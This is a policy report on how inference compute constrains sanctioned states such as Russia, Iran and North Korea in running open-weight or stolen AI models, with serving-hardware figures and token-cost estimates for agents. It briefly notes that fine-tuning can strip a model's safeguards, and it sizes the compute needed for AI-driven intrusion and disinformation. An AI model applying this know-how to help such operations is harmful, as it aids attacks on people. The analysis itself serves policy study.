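# Inference compute as a limit on mid-tier states' use of AI

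## Why having a model is not the same as being able to run it

Inference compute is the computation and hardware needed to run a trained AI model. It matters to international security because capable models have become easy to obtain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the best models anyone can download trail the best commercial ones by about four months, and a good spy service might steal a better one. But a state that downloads or steals a model still needs chips and electricity to run it. Russia, Iran and North Korea have experienced hackers and propagandists but few advanced chips, and researchers disagree about how much that shortage holds them back.

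A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, software adjusts them repeatedly until the network predicts text well. The trained weights determine what the model can do, which is why RAND, the American research institute, focused on them in its 2024 study of protecting AI models from attackers. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on suitable hardware.

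Running a model is called inference. The model takes in text as tokens, units that are on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and produces its reply one token at a time. Each token requires another round of arithmetic with the model's weights, so longer text takes more computation. Ordinary processors are slow at this, so data centres use accelerators, which are chips built for AI work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Huawei's Ascend line.

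The number of tokens per job has gone up. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a technique that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) links to large gains in mathematics, coding and science. Lennart Heim, then a RAND researcher specialising in computing power, explained in ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* that if a model takes ten seconds to answer instead of one, it occupies its GPUs for all ten, and no other user can have them. An agent is a model with software that lets it work through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser and reading the results before it takes the next step. Agents use even more tokens, and a single one can use millions before it finishes.

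### The one-off cost and the running cost

Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. The developer bears that cost once. The result, in Heim's words, is "just a file, a few gigabytes or terabytes in size", which costs next to nothing to copy.

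Unlike training, inference adds a cost with every task. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* points out that a finished model uses compute each time someone asks it a question. Ordinary software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to supply to one more user, and many people had expected AI to be the same. Carnegie Mellon University now describes inference as a challenge at least as demanding as training.

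The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has agents try to break through a simulated corporate network, with an allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a full-length attempt at advertised prices costs roughly $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. For two Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, it estimates $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model also got less far into the network. One attempt is cheap with any of these models, but ten thousand would cost between about $12,000 and $850,000. A state running the model on its own machines would need the chip time to make those attempts instead of paying per token.

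### The states in question

A "mid-tier state" here is one with capable security services but no frontier AI developer or advanced chip production of its own. Russia, Iran and North Korea are the main cases. *From State AI Ecosystems to Global APT Cyberthreats*, a study by the security company TrendAI of how state-aligned hackers adopt AI, covers those three and China. China doesn't fit the definition because it has leading AI developers and makes accelerators, even if its chips are behind Nvidia's.

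Many other countries have good intelligence services and no chip industry, but most of them can order accelerators from abroad. Russia, North Korea and Iran cannot do so legally. American export controls on AI chips apply to Russia, North Korea and countries under an arms embargo, as Heim explained in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, and Iran is under such an embargo.

Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026), a Chinese-language dispatch from the Russian state news agency, summarises a report by the Valdai Club, a Moscow discussion forum, which openly says that Russia has long been short of computing power. The report suggests that Russian developers could get more out of their scarce chips by learning from China's experience of running models on a mixture of hardware.

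### Downloading, stealing and renting by the token

The simplest way for such a state to get a capable model is to download an open-weight one, which anyone can modify and run. Many are available. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported in October that the French company Mistral had put the model's weights on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI had released its flagship, Kimi K3, in July. Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of Hugging Face downloads over the preceding year, according to Guangming Online's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

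Russian businesses already depend on this route. The country's largest cloud platforms offer the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026), which draws on reporting by the newspaper Kommersant. Customers of one platform, MTS Web Services Cloud, used 400 billion tokens from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, 11 times as many as in all of 2025. This commercial use is little evidence about the security services, but it does show that Russian data centres can serve these models to paying customers.

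A developer that releases a model's weights cannot take them back. Users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody is watching, in AISI's phrase, "only at the cost of compute". A company with a cloud account can get that compute easily, but a state under chip sanctions may struggle to get enough.

A state that wants a model its developer keeps closed would have to steal it. RAND's study set out five levels of security for model weights. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times story that places both companies at or just below level three. A laboratory at that level can keep out criminal gangs but cannot reliably stop skilled hackers working for a government. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty blog post by Banerjee, points out that a thief could then retrain the model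 to remove its safeguards. But the thief would still need machines to run it, as would someone who had downloaded an open model.

The remaining option is a hosted model, which a company runs on its own hardware and customers use over the internet. The state then needs accounts and money but no accelerators. However, it gives up secrecy and control, since the company can monitor its customers, block them or withdraw the model. Tucker (2026), in *Russia is weaponizing US-built AI to make killer drones*, reported that Russian operators use American AI for drones, cyberattack bots and fake news. But a model built in America may be hosted elsewhere. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models made up 7.5 percent of token consumption on the Russian platform Yandex AI Studio, The Moscow Times reported.

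### What it means for compute to run short

It makes little sense to ask whether Russia or Iran "has enough compute" in general. A service that wants a handful of documents translated by next month needs almost nothing. The question has to name a task, a model and a deadline: does the compute that the state can reach, whether it owns the machines or not, cover the compute that this operation needs? In tokens, the demand side is a short sum:

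tokens per second needed = (number of tasks × tokens per task) ÷ seconds available

Suppose a service wants to make 1,000 break-in attempts, each using the full 100 million tokens that AISI allowed its agents. The total of 100 billion tokens would require about 39,000 tokens per second over 30 days, or about 3,200 per second over a year. MTS customers used 400 billion tokens in half a year, an average of about 26,000 per second. The service would need about one and a half times that rate to finish in a month but about an eighth of it to finish in a year, so the deadline alone can greatly change how much capacity it needs. This comparison is only a rough guide, because a token takes far more compute on a large model than on a small one, and sales figures don't show how much spare capacity a cloud has.

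A shortage of compute can take different forms. In the most severe, the state cannot run the model at all. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Martindale (2026) noted in *Kimi K3 rocks the AI industry* that it needs serious hardware to deploy at scale. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights fill 2.8 terabytes, more than any single accelerator can hold, so the operator has to link many accelerators together. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, notes that releasing a model does not put it within everyone's reach, and gives the example of researchers who lack the resources to use a compute-heavy open-weight model. The state needs enough hardware to load the model whether it runs one task or a million.

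Once the model is running, compute limits how many copies can work at the same time, where a copy is one instance of the model working on one task. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, calculates in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that if a model needs 100 times more inference compute per task to reach a given level of performance, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies.

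The same shortage can instead slow the copies down. An operator may keep them all running at lower speed, which Ord treats as roughly equivalent to running fewer at full speed because the total work done per day is the same. For people planning an operation, the two can be very different. Writing messages to 10,000 strangers is 10,000 separate jobs, and it hardly matters if half of them finish a day later. In a break-in, each step depends on the one before, so adding copies does not make it faster. A slow agent also gives defenders more time to notice it or repair the flaw it relies on.

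### Two views of how much it matters

Writers on this subject reach opposite conclusions partly because some compare what mid-tier states can do with what the leading AI powers can do, while others compare it with what a harmful operation requires.

On one view, scarce inference compute keeps states far from the frontier minor AI powers, even when they have good model weights. Heim told ChinaTalk that a country with ten times the compute of a rival has, in effect, ten times as many AI agents working for it. He meant the United States and China, but the reasoning should apply with more force to Iran or North Korea. Reasoning models and agents widen the gap because each task uses the chips for longer, and Ord adds that stolen weights are worth less when the thief still has to pay to run them. Banerjee doubts that Russia could make money by selling access to a stolen model, because it lacks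 the GPUs to compete with OpenAI on price. Such a state might manage an occasional impressive operation, but it could not use AI across its whole security apparatus. Richer adversaries could, and they could also use their extra compute for defence.

On the other view, harmful operations need little compute, so a state can be far behind the frontier and still do a great deal of damage. In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of RAND estimated how much compute disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns would need, using past cases to set their size. He found that nearly all of them would run on consumer-grade hardware, and that ten V100s, an Nvidia data-centre chip from 2017, would cover even his upper estimates. The trend also supports this view. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on regulating AI at the point of use, describes the cost of a given capability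 as falling faster for inference than for training, with open-weight models reaching levels that used to require cloud-scale infrastructure. Even Ord makes an exception for anyone who wants high performance on only a few tasks. However, Puri's figures assume models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth the size of Kimi K3, and he concedes that nobody has fully proven that such models can carry out the campaigns he studied.

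## The hardware needed to serve a large open-weight model

The models in Puri's estimates have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and a model of that size can fit on a single gaming card. The largest open-weight models have 50 to 100 times as many parameters, so operators usually spread each copy over at least eight data-centre accelerators. The accelerators' output depends on how much memory they have, how quickly they can read it and how fast they do arithmetic. A chip can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another, which matters to states with little choice of chips.

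### Loading the weights

Before a model can answer anything, the operator has to load all of its weights, ideally into the accelerators' own fast memory. The space they need is:

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers choose how precisely to store each parameter. Two bytes per parameter used to be standard, but many recent models use one byte or half a byte for most of their weights, with a small loss of accuracy. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and 1.4 terabytes at half a byte. The published files are larger, at about 1.56 terabytes according to Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), because Moonshot kept some parts of the network in more precise formats.

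Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning its network contains many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, lists 896 experts, 16 of which are used for each token. These 16 experts and the parts of the network used for every token have 104 billion active parameters in total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active. The mixture-of-experts design saves much arithmetic but no memory, because the next token may need any of the experts.

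### Prefill and decode

When a request arrives, the accelerators first process the input in a stage called prefill. The whole input is available from the start, so they can process thousands of tokens in parallel. In the next stage, called decode, the model generates its output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Each active parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so:

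operations per token ≈ 2 × active parameters

That is about 208 billion operations for Kimi K3 and 98 billion for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The formula leaves out attention, the step that relates each token to the earlier text and takes more work as the text gets longer. During prefill, a chip can read a block of weights once and apply it to thousands of tokens, so reading the weights takes little of the total time and the speed of prefill depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic.

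In decode, the chips have to read the active weights again for every new token, and they do very little arithmetic with each one. The rate at which a chip can read its own memory, called memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling:

tokens per second for one request ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights

An Nvidia H20-141GB chip reads about 4.8 terabytes per second from memory. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's active parameters took up one byte each, a node of eight such chips could generate at most about 780 tokens per second for a single request. Real speeds are much lower, partly because the chips also have to exchange partial results.

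Speculative decoding partly overcomes this limit. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. The check takes little longer than writing a single token, because the chips' arithmetic units would otherwise be mostly idle. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the developers of vLLM, a free program for serving models, reports that the technique raised the speed for one user from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GB300s, which are among Nvidia's newest accelerators.

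### Serving many requests at once

An operator who runs one request at a time wastes most of the hardware's capacity. With batching, the chips generate a token for each of many requests every time they read the model's weights. Larger batches slow each request but increase total output.

Memory limits the size of the batch. To avoid processing the whole text again for every new token, the system stores intermediate results for the text so far in what is called the KV cache. Each running request needs its own, and it generally grows with the length of the text:

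simultaneous requests ≤ (total memory − weights − working space) ÷ KV cache per request

Eight B300 accelerators together have about 2.3 terabytes of memory. Kimi K3's weights leave about 0.74 terabytes free, or 93 gigabytes per accelerator. SGLang, the project behind another free serving program, puts the model's KV cache at about 27 kilobytes per token on each accelerator. A million-token request would therefore take up 27 gigabytes on every accelerator, and only three would fit at once. About 34 requests of 100,000 tokens each would fit. Both counts are slightly too high because the software also needs working memory.

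The model's design has a large effect on this number. Only 24 of Kimi K3's 93 layers keep a cache that grows with the text, and the others keep a fixed-size record. If all 93 layers worked like those 24, a million-token request would need about 105 gigabytes per accelerator by SGLang's calculation, and the node in this example could not hold even one.

Adding memory increases the space for KV cache by a larger proportion, because the model's weights take up the same space regardless. A B300 has 50% more memory than its predecessor, the B200. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro on nodes of each and found room for about 43 million tokens of KV cache on the B300s and 22 million on the B200s.

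### What Kimi K3 needs

vLLM's deployment guide, *Kimi K3*, lists the model's smallest supported set-up as eight GB300s or eight of AMD's MI355X or MI350X accelerators, and recommends several nodes for production traffic. The cloud company Runpod ran the model on one node of eight B300s, at a rental price of $71.92 an hour, with the context limited to 128,000 tokens. A single node of B200s has too little memory, so operators need two.

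Older chips can also run Kimi K3. Hyperstack, another cloud company, loaded it onto 32 H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The four nodes holding the chips rent for $64 an hour in total. The model answered questions and used tools, with its full million-token context window available. Nvidia's own guide, *Kimi-K3*, uses 32 H200s for one copy. Hyperstack's test is good evidence that a state with 32 H100s could use the model, but it was a single run, so it is very little evidence of how much work the model would get done.

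Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them, for efficiency, according to Hyperstack. Each token uses 16 of the model's 896 experts, so with 56 requests running, each expert receives an average of one token per step. The chips then read an expert's weights from memory to process a single token. With 1,000 requests, the same read would serve about 18 tokens. A large cluster has room for that many requests, and fast links let it send each token to the accelerator that holds the right expert. A state with a smaller cluster or slower links can still run the model, but each token will take up more of its chips' time.

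Measurements on small clusters vary widely. OpenZeka got about 1,760 to 1,860 tokens per second in total from eight B300s handling 64 requests, but the test used prompts and replies of 128 tokens. With prompts of 8,000 tokens and replies of 2,000, the cloud company Lambda got 298 output tokens per second from 16 B200s handling 32 requests. The longer texts explain part of the gap, and software may explain some of the rest. Quilici and colleagues found that Kimi K3 ran badly on B200s for weeks because speculative decoding did not work when vLLM split the model's layers between nodes.

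### DeepSeek-V4-Pro on a weakened chip

The H20 is a useful test case for states under sanctions. Nvidia designed it for China after the United States restricted exports of faster chips, and cut its arithmetic speed far more than its memory bandwidth. In August 2026, LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* reported detailed measurements of the model running on H20s, from work with engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group.

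At half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's weights take up about 0.8 terabytes, or slightly more because some parts use a full byte. A node of eight H20-141GB chips has 1.13 terabytes of memory, so the whole model fits, but the remaining memory is enough for only one request of a million tokens. LMSYS therefore recommends spreading the model over two nodes for quick replies and four for the largest volume of work.

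Prefill ran on separate nodes with a cheaper 96-gigabyte version of the chip, since this stage does not need to keep a cache for every active request. Two nodes together processed up to 16,900 input tokens per second, or 8,450 per node, enough for one node to process about 730 million tokens a day. Throughput was lower for short prompts, at about 3,600 tokens per second per node for 4,000-token inputs. A million-token prompt took 79 seconds on two nodes and 44 seconds on four.

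For decode, LMSYS ran the model on 32 accelerators and varied the length of the text and the number of requests:

| Text length (tokens) | Requests per accelerator | Output tokens per second per accelerator | Output tokens per day per accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 75 | 6.5 million |
| 4,000 | 32 | 703 | 61 million |
| 128,000 | 16 | 488 | 42 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 67 | 5.8 million |
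| 1 million | 4 | 177 | 15 million |

The daily figures are the measured rate multiplied by the 86,400 seconds in a day. They hold only if the operator always has enough work to keep every slot full, which for the 61 million figure means 1,024 short requests running at once across the cluster. They also leave out the machines needed for prefill.

With a million tokens of text, the best output falls to about a quarter, from 703 tokens per second to 177. Most of the loss comes from limited memory. When each accelerator handles just one request, going from 4,000 tokens to a million lowers its speed by only 11 percent, from 75 tokens per second to 67. But the accelerator has room for 32 of the short requests and only four of the long ones, so it loses most of the benefit of batching. DeepSeek had already reduced the memory needed. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developer's technical report, states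 that the KV cache at this length is a tenth of the size that the previous model needed.

### Why weak chips lose less in decode

LMSYS compared the H20-141GB with published results for the B300. In the number formats each system used, the B300 has about 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed but only 1.67 times the memory bandwidth. For a single request, a node of B300s generated at most 384 tokens per second and a node of H20s at most 271, a ratio of 1.42. The B300's advantage in arithmetic made little difference because decoding one request uses little of the available arithmetic capacity.

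Prefill uses much more of a chip's arithmetic capacity, so an H20 should fall much further behind in prefill than in decode. It should also fall further behind in decode when the batch is large, because the chip then does more calculation each time it reads the weights. A state with weak chips would therefore do best at jobs with short inputs and long outputs, such as writing posts from a brief prompt. It would do worse at searching through millions of stolen documents, where nearly all the work is prefill.

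### Counting agents instead of tokens

The number of agents a data centre can run is hard to estimate from token rates alone, because an agent writes a short instruction, waits for a tool to finish, then sends its whole history back to the model along with the result. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, created the AA-AgentPerf benchmark to count agents directly.

Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recordings of coding agents fixing problems in public software. A session can last 200 turns. Inputs range from about 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average 27,000, while the typical output is only about 150 tokens, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*. The testers double the number of agents until the system becomes too slow, then narrow down the largest number it can sustain. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro,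 the easiest target requires at least 20 tokens per second on 75 percent of requests and a first token within ten seconds on 95 percent. The hardest target raises the minimum speed to 180 tokens per second and shortens the time limit for the first token to three seconds.

Artificial Analysis publishes its results as live charts, but Nvidia gave the June 2026 numbers for the easiest target in a blog post, though it described that target as 30 tokens per second rather than 20. The H200 served 1.4 agents per accelerator and about 2,600 per megawatt. The GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked accelerators, served 57.5 per accelerator and about 61,400 per megawatt. For single nodes, Daniel Vaughan's *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026), a post on a software blog, lists 21,053 agents per megawatt with the B300 and 3,551 with AMD's MI355X.

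The benchmark result of 1.4 agents per accelerator, or 11 for a node of eight H200s, probably understates what older chips can do. Nvidia's engineers tuned the B300 and GB300 systems, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 and MI355X itself and warns that both may have more room for improvement. LMSYS's measurements of the H20-141GB support this. That chip has as much memory as the H200 and slower arithmetic, yet each one handled 16 requests of 128,000 tokens at about 30 tokens per second per request. The two tests are not equivalent, because LMSYS did the prefill on other machines, whereas the H200s in the benchmark did both prefill and decoding. But the gap is large enough that a skilled operator should be able to serve well over 1.4 agents per H200.

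The figures for agents per megawatt, however, need to be adjusted down, because Artificial Analysis counts only the electricity used by the accelerators and their memory, and leaves out processors, networking and cooling. Nvidia's numbers imply a little under one kilowatt per GB300. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) allows 2.17 kilowatts per B200, including the rest of the data centre. A megawatt from the grid might therefore support about half as many agents as the benchmark suggests.

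### Throughput figures that include cached tokens

Artificial Analysis has since changed its main measure to total tokens per second, which is easy to misread because it includes many input tokens that take very little computation. When an agent sends back its history, the system usually still has most of that text in the KV cache and needs to process only the new part. The *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* states that the total includes these cached tokens.

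Input tokens can make up nearly all of the tokens in a coding agent's request. Quilici and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, built their benchmark from recordings of coding agents used by the firm's staff. In their tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the median request had 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens. The cache can supply more than 95 percent of the input in such sessions.

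SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* reports 3,976 tokens per second per accelerator on this kind of work. Lambda got 298 output tokens per second from 16 of the same chips, or about 19 per chip, roughly 1/200 of the SemiAnalysis rate. The SemiAnalysis figure appears to include input tokens as well as output tokens. If output made up the same share as in the median request, the figure would include only about 19 output tokens per second. This match with Lambda's result is partly luck, because the two tests used different workloads. Still, treating 3,976 as the output rate would greatly overestimate a state's capacity.

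### Huawei chips, mixed machines and consumer hardware

Huawei's Ascend accelerators can serve DeepSeek-V4-Pro commercially. Shan and colleagues report that the DeepSeek V4 models worked on the Ascend 950DT on the day of their release, and that DeepSeek has served part of its paid traffic on Huawei chips since then. When DeepSeek released V3 and R1, only Nvidia's software worked on the first day. Huawei now sells one version of the 950 for prefill and a more expensive one, with faster memory, for decode.

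It is less clear how many tokens an Ascend produces. Huawei publishes the time per decode step, but with speculative decoding a step can yield one token or several, depending on how many guessed tokens were right. To estimate output, users have to multiply the number of steps by the average number of tokens per step in their own work. Shan and colleagues had measured the chip by June but held back the comparison with Nvidia's for a later article.

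An operator with too little accelerator memory can keep part of the model in a computer's ordinary memory and use the main processors for some of the computation. Moonshot AI's guides give results for this approach with its earlier Kimi K2 models, which have about a trillion parameters. On a machine with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia L20s, a modest data-centre card, it reports 578 input and 46 output tokens per second for Kimi K2 Thinking, shared among 37 requests. For the newer Kimi K2.6 on similar hardware, it reports 640 input and 24.5 output tokens per second, shared among 48 requests.

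At those rates the whole machine would generate between two and four million tokens a day, less than a tenth of what LMSYS got from a single H20 with a different model. Each of the 48 requests received about one token every two seconds. That is far too slow for a large group of agents but would be enough for an analyst who can leave a few jobs running overnight.

Gaming cards typically have 24 or 32 gigabytes of memory. A 30-billion-parameter model at half a byte per parameter takes up 15 gigabytes, so it fits on one card with room for a KV cache. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the smaller counterpart of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 284 billion parameters and would need at least seven 24-gigabyte cards. Gaming cards can also help retrain much larger models. According to Moonshot's guide, a user with two Nvidia 4090s and almost two terabytes of ordinary memory can fine-tune Kimi K2.6 at about 45 tokens per second.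 This is slow, but the operator has to fine-tune the model only once, and fine-tuning is one way to remove a model's safeguards.

Apple's desktop machines can hold unusually large models because their processors and graphics units share one pool of memory. Apple has sold the Mac Studio with up to 512 gigabytes, which is enough for DeepSeek-V4-Flash but not for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The machine reads its memory at about 0.8 terabytes per second, and the smaller model has 13 billion active parameters. The bandwidth formula gives a ceiling of roughly 60 to 125 tokens per second for one request, depending on how precisely the operator stores the weights. Actual speeds would be lower. Prefill would be a greater weakness, since these machines do arithmetic much more slowly than data-centre accelerators.

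### The software skill that efficient serving takes

The same chips can do very different amounts of work depending on who sets them up. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro came out, AMD's MI355X could run it at only one or two tokens per second per user. Shan and colleagues found that AMD's engineers raised throughput more than a hundredfold in 26 days, mainly by replacing slow general-purpose code with routines written for the chip. Nvidia's B200 ran the model well from the start, but six weeks of software improvements still raised its output per megawatt by about two thirds.

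LMSYS got similar gains on the H20. Its engineers raised output from 320 to 703 tokens per second per accelerator when serving 32 short requests. Merging two steps of the calculation added 44 percent in one test, because the chip no longer had to write out a result and read it back. Storing the weights and cache more compactly let the two-node set-up hold ten times as much text.

Mistakes can be hard to notice. Shan and colleagues describe a fault in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving program, which had a routine built for models of a different size from DeepSeek-V4-Pro. At first, a check in the program stopped it with an error message when it tried to load the model. Nvidia's engineers removed the check instead of fixing the routine, and for more than a week the program ran without crashing but produced corrupted output. An intelligence service with a small technical team could easily blame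 the model for a problem like this.

Older chips perform worse when nobody writes software for them. The H100 and H200, from Nvidia's Hopper generation, run Kimi K3 poorly, and SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this more to a lack of software work than to the hardware. By August 2026, Nvidia put the throughput per megawatt of its newer GB300 at up to 15 times the H200's for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and up to 80 times for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's larger size explains some of the gap between those figures, but neglected software probably explains some of it too.

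Much of this work is public. vLLM and SGLang are free, and LMSYS is contributing code from its H20 project to SGLang, so a state that runs a popular open-weight model on common Nvidia chips can download most of the expertise along with the weights. It gets less help if its chips are unusual or if it has stolen a closed model. LMSYS (2026) explains that Kimi K3's design was so unfamiliar that none of SGLang's existing routines for running experts worked with it unchanged. Moonshot worked with the developers of the serving programs to prepare for that release. A state that stole a closed model's weights without the developer's code might have to work out the model's structure and write the serving software itself.

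## How reasoning models and agents raise the compute used per task

A state's hardware limits how many tokens it can produce per second. The number of tasks it can complete depends on how many tokens each one takes, which ranges from about a thousand for a chatbot's answer to billions for the longest jobs that agents attempt. Developers have raised the number of tokens per task because a model that uses more tokens usually gets better results. They call this inference scaling, and there are several ways to do it.

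### Long chains of reasoning

The simplest way to raise the compute used per task is to have the model write more before it answers. Ord estimated in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a typical answer from a GPT-4-level model takes about 1,000 tokens. A reasoning model may write many times that. AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues allowed up to 16,000 tokens of reasoning per call in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026). While reasoning, the model splits the problem into steps, tries an approach, checks the result and goes back if it looks wrong. Developers train it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that ends in a correct answer.

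Generating thirty times as many reasoning tokens takes at least thirty times as much compute. The extra compute is used in decode, the stage where weak chips are at the smallest disadvantage. But long reasoning also fills the KV cache, so the same chips can serve fewer requests at once.

### Many attempts at the same task

An operator can also run a task several times and keep the best result. Ten attempts cost about ten times as many tokens as one. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then:

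chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts were independent, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would have a 51 percent chance of at least one success in 14 attempts, and a 90 percent chance in 45. Real gains are often smaller, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

The operator also has to recognise the good attempt. Operators can use tests to check software, but in other fields they use a majority vote or a second model, which are less reliable. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit repeated answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Further submissions raised the share of questions solved by 25 percentage points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when it did not. A real user would gain less than even the 9 points, because the researchers counted a question as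 solved if any answer was right, while a user would have to pick one.

### Agents that reread a growing history

An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, so its token use grows with both the number of calls and the length of the history, as *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on reducing the cost of coding agents, explains. If an agent starts with s tokens of text and each step adds another a tokens, then:

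tokens read in n steps = n × s + a × n × (n − 1) ÷ 2

An agent that starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step reads about 6 million tokens in 100 steps, although its history never exceeds 110,000. In 200 steps it reads about 22 million, nearly four times as many. Developers limit this growth by having the model replace older parts of the history with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues did so whenever the history passed 130,000 tokens. Once the model starts summarizing, the total number of tokens read grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

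*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight models trying to fix 500 bugs in public software. On average, a fix took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a coding puzzle answered in one go, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Most of the tokens were input that the model had read in earlier steps.

These ratios exaggerate the difference in computing work, because the system avoids most of the rereading by using the KV cache. In the 100-step example, it would process only about 110,000 new input tokens. But the cache takes up memory while the agent is working. If the operator runs short of memory and has to delete the cache between steps, the chips must process the history from scratch each time. Prefill, the work that weak chips do worst, could then total up to 6 million tokens, about 54 times as many.

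The number of tokens a task takes also depends on the model. Bai and colleagues found that Moonshot's older Kimi K2 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per task than OpenAI's GPT-5 and had the lowest accuracy of the eight models tested. About half of the times Kimi K2 opened or edited a file, it was repeating something it had already done to that file. Newer open models may use fewer tokens, but a state that can use only the models others release may need more tokens for the same task.

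### Several agents on one task

A larger system divides a job among agents that each keep their own history. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quoted Anthropic's figures for a research tool in which a lead agent hands parts of a question to other agents. The tool scored 90.2 percent higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, and single agents used about four times as many. Bai and colleagues measured a far higher factor of 1,200 for agents fixing software, probably because that work takes many more steps than the average agent job at Anthropic. Anthropic and Bai and colleagues may also have counted reread text differently.

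Agents use some of their tokens to check each other's work. *Tokenomics* (2026), a study from Concordia University in Montreal, examined a team of GPT-5 agents on 30 software projects and found that code review used 59 percent of all tokens.

In an extreme example from September 2026, OpenAI set a large group of agents to work on famous open problems in mathematics. According to OpenAI's account, which Willison quoted, the agents resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after the first one started. They used about 130 billion output tokens on that problem, or roughly 410,000 per second. At the rate LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 128,000-token texts, about 840 H20s would have to run continuously to match that speed. Processing the input would require additional chips, as would using a larger model.

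### Tokens by size of task

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the number of tokens agents needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take. Its data cover 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises, using the successful run with the fewest tokens for each. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work, and billions on a week's work. Results vary widely around this trend.

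| Work | Tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Typical answer from a GPT-4-level model | about 1,000 (output) | Forethought |
| One Humanity's Last Exam question, usual test limit | 64,000 | McFadyen and colleagues |
| One SWE-Bench Pro software task, usual test limit | about 470,000 to 16 million | McFadyen and colleagues |
| Task that takes a skilled person an hour | millions | AISI |
| Task that takes a skilled person a week | billions | AISI |
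| Navier–Stokes problem | about 130 billion (output) | OpenAI, quoted by Willison |

The limits are what testers usually allow, and many runs use less. Most of the agent figures include reread input, so they are not directly comparable with the output-only figures.

### Why each improvement costs a multiple of the last

OpenAI drew wide attention to inference scaling in September 2024 with a chart it published when announcing o1, its first reasoning model. The chart showed o1's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rising in roughly a straight line as the model used more compute per question. But the compute axis was logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplied compute by the same factor. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that Ord read the chart as a rise in accuracy from about 20 to about 80 percent for 100 times the compute.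 This reading is approximate, because the chart has few points and no numbers on the compute axis.

A straight line on such an axis means:

score = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Ord reads b as 30 percentage points, so each tenfold increase in compute adds 30 points. Each extra ten points requires about 2.15 times as much compute as before. If the model uses one unit of compute to score 20 percent, it needs 2.15 units for 30 percent, 46 for 70 percent and 100 for 80 percent. Going from 70 to 80 percent takes 54 more units, about 46 times the increase needed to go from 20 to 30 percent.

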